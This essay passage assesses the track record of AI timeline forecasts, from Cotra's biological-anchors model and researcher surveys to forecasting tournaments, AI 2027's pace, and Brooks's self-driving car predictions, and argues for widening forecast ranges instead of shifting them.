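In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky called using biology to predict when AGI will arrive a trick that never works. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can build a 20-watt computer. Yudkowsky thought the brain's processing power was no better a guide, because a machine that works differently from a brain could need far more or far less computation. He also expected researchers to find new approaches that forecasts assuming steady algorithmic progress would miss. If the existing approach would produce AGI only in the 2050s, he thought somebody would probably find a better one first.

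Scott Alexander partly defends Cotra in Astral Codex Ten. By early 2026, he writes, no new approach had made her calculation irrelevant, and AI had mostly kept improving as researchers increased computation. The strangest anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, would barely have changed the result. Alexander isn't sure whether the averaging worked or Cotra was lucky. He also credits Yudkowsky for expecting AGI before 2050, even though the new approach Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared.

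The defence has two weaknesses. Two bad estimates that cancel out give no reason to trust the estimate between them. Some progress also came from sources that Cotra didn't measure. Reasoning models improved by reasoning for longer before answering, and GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training computation, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this change too small to upset a calculation spanning twelve orders of magnitude. That is fair for the long-run date, but a shift of a year or two matters a lot to someone forecasting 2028.

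Repairing a forecast is also easy once you know which number was wrong. A reader in 2020 could not have known to correct the rate of algorithmic progress rather than the price of chips or the size of the brain. The blogger Nostalgebraist came close when he complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two doubtful numbers, but he mainly criticized the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for some of the growth rates.

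Alexander is comparing Cotra's forecast with current opinion. AGI has not arrived, so nobody knows whether her forecast of the 2050s is wrong. If AGI arrives in 2055, she will have been right for partly wrong reasons, and the corrected model that gives 2030 will have been wrong.

### Dates that depend on the question

Intuition-based forecasts can move just as far without anyone changing their assumptions about AI. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for HLMI (2047) and full automation of labour (2116) were 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022 as well.

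The researchers don't know why forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation differ. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a real job may make its difficulties more vivid. Some respondents may also have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would adopt the machines.

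A subtler change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and the other half gave its probability within a fixed number of years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The researchers don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts, so they average the two.

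Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that in the raw answers the median respondent expected a 50% chance of full automation in 70 years, compared with 20 years for HLMI. Respondents asked for the probability of full automation within 50 years typically said 10%. Adamczewski combined all the versions of the questions and put the median expert's 50% date at 2073. This differs from 2047 partly because he used the median probability for each year, while the original analysis used the mean. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

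Adamczewski also found that the HLMI result had received far more publicity than the result for full automation. Someone who knows the survey only from news coverage has probably heard only the earlier date. This is the selection problem from premise 2, occurring among the answers to a single survey.

The survey has an advantage over a list of famous predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The wide gaps therefore probably come from people having no settled date in mind until someone asks for one, rather than from an unusual set of volunteers.

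### The case that models do better

Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2014 that models had done better than expert judgement at predicting AI. Part of their evidence was general research on experts, who tend to do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it. Forecasting human-level AI is clearly a unique task without quick feedback. On such tasks, experts can often do better by designing a simple model and using its answer than by relying on their own judgement.

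Armstrong and colleagues took their main evidence about AI itself from Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers assessed 172 of its statements about 2009, allowing two years' grace. They rated the statements true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments and false or weakly false in 46%, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was impressive for such specific predictions, but Kurzweil's own investigations had found 102 out of 108 correct. They therefore concluded that his model of exponential growth in computing deserved more trust than his judgement.

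This is thin support for a general rule. Kurzweil used judgement to work out how faster computers would change daily life, so the 42% is a score for his model and his judgement together. Nobody scored a comparable set of predictions made without a model. A second group of volunteers marked 57% of its assessments false or weakly false, though their test was less rigorous. (Simple trend lines later beat individual forecasters in a tournament, which the next section describes.)

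Another of Armstrong and colleagues' cases points the other way. The plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference divided intelligence into separate problems, and its writers included some of the best-qualified people in the world. Hubert Dreyfus was an outsider who relied on his own judgement and on a pattern he saw in the field's past. Armstrong and colleagues admit that, by any reasonable measure, the plan should have been more reliable than Dreyfus's criticism, but it turned out to be much less reliable.

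They also point out that a forecaster can use a well-tested hardware trend to predict when computers will reach a certain speed, but must still judge whether that speed will be enough for AI. The trend is fairly robust, because computers would probably still have improved exponentially if history had gone slightly differently, with other companies or other kinds of chip. There is no similar reason to trust a forecaster's judgment of how much speed AI needs.

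### How much credit the method has earned

A fair comparison would need many forecasts of each kind, made in the same years about the same event, and would have to wait for that event. There are only a handful of hardware forecasts, made by people who often knew each other's work, and none has been tested against the arrival of human-level AI. Citing only Legg's 2028 and Moravec's later dates because they now look sensible would bias the comparison, since Moravec's earlier dates and Kurzweil's 2012 came from the same method.

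Cotra's model and the surveys are only roughly comparable because their definitions differ. Cotra's median was 2053, while the HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the model's date will have been about 23 years too late and the researchers' dates about 30. Both would be large errors in the opposite direction from Minsky's.

One clear advantage of the model is that people could find its mistake. Cotra stated a rate of algorithmic progress, others measured it, and Crox could replace it. Nobody can correct a respondent's forecast of HLMI in 2047 this way, because it has no parts to check. This is a reason to discount each part of a hardware forecast separately.

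Suppose someone thinks human-level AI needs between 100 times and a trillion times today's effective compute, and considers every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate of 10.7-fold a year, the chance of having enough within ten years is 83%. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, the chance is 36%. Someone who considers the two rates equally likely should put the chance at 59%, which is 24 percentage points lower than if the recent rate were sure to continue. That reduction comes from uncertainty about chips, money and algorithms, not from the record of failed predictions.

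Those failures are evidence about whether enough computation will produce human-level AI without a further long wait. The supercomputers Moravec predicted arrived on time, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. If that experience lowers someone's confidence that computation will be enough from 100% to 80%, the overall chance falls by 12 points, from 59% to 47%.

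## How forecasts of AI progress since 2016 have turned out

No predicted date for human-level AI can turn out right until human-level AI arrives. But since 2016 forecasters have also made hundreds of smaller predictions about AI, such as when it would write a good school essay or how much its makers would earn, and many of these can now be checked. They can turn out wrong in either direction, so they are a fairer test of whether AI forecasters lean towards early dates, as premise 3 requires.

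### Two surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, which ranged from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. The researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and their date for a high-school history essay, 2023, was exactly right. Only one result fell outside the range they had given. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it hadn't.

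About half of the milestones were still open in 2023. One was for AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and the researchers' median date for it was 2066. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so that date was about 40 years too late.

Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken the earlier one. By Alexander's count a year later, nine milestones had arrived sooner than this group expected. None had arrived later, but none could have, because the group's earliest median date was 2024. Eight of the nine arrived when the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of having happened, which is better evidence of a problem with the forecasts. If their probabilities had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that early.

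Those eight surprises were not independent, because ChatGPT alone passed five of the milestones three months after the survey closed. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although it had done so in 2019, so some of them did not know what AI could already do.

Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and give about the same number whenever anyone asks. The typical milestone moved three years further into the future between the two surveys, which were six years apart. If he is right, the good result of 2016 was partly luck, because "about six years" was a good answer in 2016 but a bad one in 2022.

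### Forecasting for prizes

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. A July 2021 review of 64 Metaculus questions about AI found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much progress.

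Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions, but forecasters erred in opposite directions on different kinds of question. They underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that error.

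Prieto doubts that we can learn much about AI from some of these measures. One computing measure, for example, covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasts were also not very good. About 70% of them beat a guess that treated every possible answer as equally likely, and their average score was well below the site's usual standard.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks. Its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Four of these were about AI test results, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

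| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Although the superforecasters did worse in every row of the table, the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The superforecasters were still skilled at forecasting, but their skill gave them no advantage on AI.

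Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. This gives some support to Armstrong and colleagues' view that simple models outperform expert judgement. But many of the questions favoured these rules, because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

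### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter, filled in a survey about the year ahead. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they are a useful sample of people with short timelines. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
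| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
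| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the tests, the typical forecaster was close to right or somewhat too cautious, except on SWE-bench Verified. When forecasters gave an 80% range for a test score, it contained the actual score between 70% and 87% of the time, so their confidence was about right too.

They did much worse at forecasting the companies' revenue. The survey had given them an outdated revenue figure, from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that a newer one would have raised the median forecast only to about $19 billion. From that newer figure, revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, whereas many forecasters seem to have assumed it would double or triple.

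People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the tests about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. Accuracy about next year's scores therefore barely helps us decide whose date for HLMI to believe. Similarly, the more accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not lean toward any particular view of long-term risks.

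### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best test of an aggressive forecast because it gives many dated figures. The AI Futures Project graded its own first batch of predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, ten months of progress in the scenario would take about 15 months.

The shortfall varied by measure. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as the scenario predicted, though its revenue was slightly above the forecast. AI also sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the writers had overestimated the speedup at the starting point. Progress on the 80% time horizon was 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the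 writers' published graph, which contained an error, and 104% when measured against a typical run of their model.

The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the writers averaged by category instead. They were grading their own work, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the method that gave the lower figure.

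By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had been published sixteen months earlier, so progress was between two and five months behind it. AI 2027 had a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. If that date slipped in the same proportion, it would fall between about May 2027 and January 2028.

Three months later, in November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's study of Anthropic to estimate that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. This is a single measure with a wide margin of error, whereas the 70–90% figure covers many. But the group's forecasts had been slightly too fast on most measures, and now seemed much too slow on the one it considered most important.

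### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd's October 2026 review describes the most striking forecasting errors. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and he compares the formal forecasts he made there with those of other panellists and with forecasts from elsewhere. The revenue figures below are annualised, meaning they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
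|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
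| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| A major unsolved mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: median about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most panellists', and AI had passed both by the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for his caution. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score is doubling at regular intervals, the step from 10% to 20% takes as long as the step from 2% to 4%, but he had tended to think of it as much larger. After he corrected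 both mistakes, his forecasts were more accurate.

The largest error in the table concerns mathematics. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar award. Less than two years later, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the equations that describe how fluids flow.

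Better-informed people also missed it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that comes to about 5% for the first ten months. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

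Todd found that company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly. Someone who expected whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd has a stake in these results, because his own 2025 article about AGI by 2030 looks better if other people expected too little progress. He also picked the forecasts from outside the panel after their results were known, and progress was unusually fast during the 18 months he covered. His table overstates how surprised people were in general, since the AI Digest's readers predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were within a percentage point. But Todd reports his own errors at length, including his forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks too high.

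### Driverless cars, radiologists and household robots

The most embarrassing forecasts of the same period were about self-driving cars rather than test scores. Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has marked them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also reproduces 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his marking none had come true.

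Brooks marks the predictions strictly. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver, but a car that can't interpret a situation can request guidance from a person in a control room, and Brooks doesn't count that as driving itself. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 lent his view some support. The cars handled more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions across the city. A more lenient marker might say that a few of the 18 predictions have now come true, but years late.

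Waymo's driverless service is nevertheless large now. In September 2026 it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California, although the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Elon Musk's promises for Tesla have fared worse. In October 2025 he said that the company's taxi service in Austin, which still had a safety worker in every car, would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. By November he was talking of doubling the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60 cars. He had also promised to expand to six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla reached none of them.

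In a well-known 2016 forecast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. His advice was mistaken, but he may still have been right about the scans, because radiologists do more than read images and a hospital can keep employing them even if software does that task better.

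Brooks thinks his own predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He had expected that 2025 was the earliest a laboratory robot could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. Nobody has yet shown one that convinces him, and he now thinks even a demonstration may not come this decade. But most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" some year, and if that year is 2028, the prediction is correct whether the thing happens in 2028, in 2128 or never. Delay therefore helps such predictions, whereas it could only count against the dates the early AI pioneers gave.

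Brooks could still turn out to be wrong about driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in his words, "looks and feels like this". He hasn't marked the prediction wrong, because people in a control room assist the cars.

Another of Brooks's predictions is less certain than he thinks. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared this prediction safe because Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. But Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo had already reached 14 cities at the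 start of September. If it keeps adding the same number of cities each month, it will have about 32 by the end of 2027 and Brooks will be right. It will pass 50 around the middle of that year if it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each month.

### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

A common summary of this record is that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it will change anything. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

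It is roughly true that forecasts of AI progress made since 2019 have been too cautious. The 2016 survey was not too cautious by Alexander's scoring, and the forecasts for 2025 were closer to accurate than to cautious. Two groups independently overestimated how well AI would do on SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low. Customers were paying AI companies far more than superforecasters, the AI Digest's readers or even *AI 2027* predicted, which suggests that they found the products useful. People were also using AI for more of their work than most forecasters had expected. Forecasts for the wider economy have been about right so far. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

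The distinction between software and physical machines may better explain which forecasts were too optimistic. Anyone with a browser can use a new model on the day of its release, but a driverless taxi has to be built, insured and approved city by city, and a robot that helps old people out of bed has to do it without dropping them. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about physical machines unrelated to AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the plants captured 0.01 million. A general habit of optimism or caution can't explain why the same people were far too optimistic about climate technology but too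 pessimistic about AI.

This division has exceptions too. Brooks admits that he never foresaw the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. Nobody proposed the division before seeing the results, which is a reason to test it on new forecasts before trusting it.

If it holds, it affects some forecasts of human-level AI more than others. HLMI includes physical work, so the late arrival of driverless cars and household robots is a good reason to add time to forecasts of it, but a much weaker reason to add time to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, which wouldn't need to do physical work.

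### What recent underestimates do to the discount

Enthusiasts can draw the bold conclusion that if forecasts in the 1960s were too early and forecasts in the 2020s are too late, perhaps we should now expect human-level AI sooner than people say.

The recent record is also biased. In December 2026, we can score a forecast that AI will do something in 2054 only if AI has already done it. Every long-range forecast about AI's abilities that has been settled so far must therefore have been too late, just as every settled forecast of human-level AI must have been too early. Todd's table leaves out researchers who gave 2054 for something AI hasn't done yet, and their forecasts may turn out to be right or decades too early. Short forecasts with a fixed closing date, such as those for 2025, avoid this bias and show much smaller errors.

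The underestimates also share causes. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and raised scores in mathematics, programming and science together, so anyone who failed to foresee them would have been wrong about many tests at once. If the failed predictions of Good, Minsky and Simon count as fewer than three independent errors, a sceptic can argue that these underestimates should also count as fewer independent errors than their number suggests.

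Even more important, most of the large underestimates of AI came from people who didn't hold short timelines, such as superforecasters and the typical survey respondent. The argument from the record is used to discount short timelines, but these errors are a reason to move the dates of the people who made them earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies warn of. A correction for past underestimates would affect those forecasts most.

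By contrast, *AI 2027*, the most aggressive published scenario, was a little too fast on most measures until the autumn of 2026. If a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years is too fast by the same proportion as *AI 2027* was in August, correcting the error raises their median wait from ten years to between 11 and 14. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the probability within ten years falls to between 38% and 46%, a discount of 4 to 12 percentage points. The November measurement would shrink or reverse that discount, but it covers only one measure at one company.

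A more cautious response to errors in both directions is to widen the range of dates without moving the median. The table shows this for three people, each of whom starts with an 80% range from half their median wait to twice it, then widens it to between a quarter of the median and four times it. The calculation assumes the wait follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Median wait | Chance within ten years, narrow range | Chance within ten years, wide range |
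|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 90% | 74% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 10% | 26% |

Widening the forecast lowers the confident enthusiast's probability of an early date by 16 points, raises the confident sceptic's by 16, and leaves even odds unchanged. People who cite the unreliability of AI forecasts as an argument for late dates usually think of the enthusiast in the first row and forget the sceptic in the third.

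The case for widening is stronger than the case for reversing the discount, because almost all the recent surprises concern tests, mathematics and money. Someone like Ege Erdil, who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to the distance remaining, can accept every figure in Todd's review and still expect AGI to take decades, but can no longer say that people who forecast AI reliably expect too much of it. For software, that argument for discounting short timelines has lost most of its support. The gap between test scores and human-level AI is still a reason to discount them, since none of these forecasts measured it.

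One question from the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91), because both groups thought this more likely.
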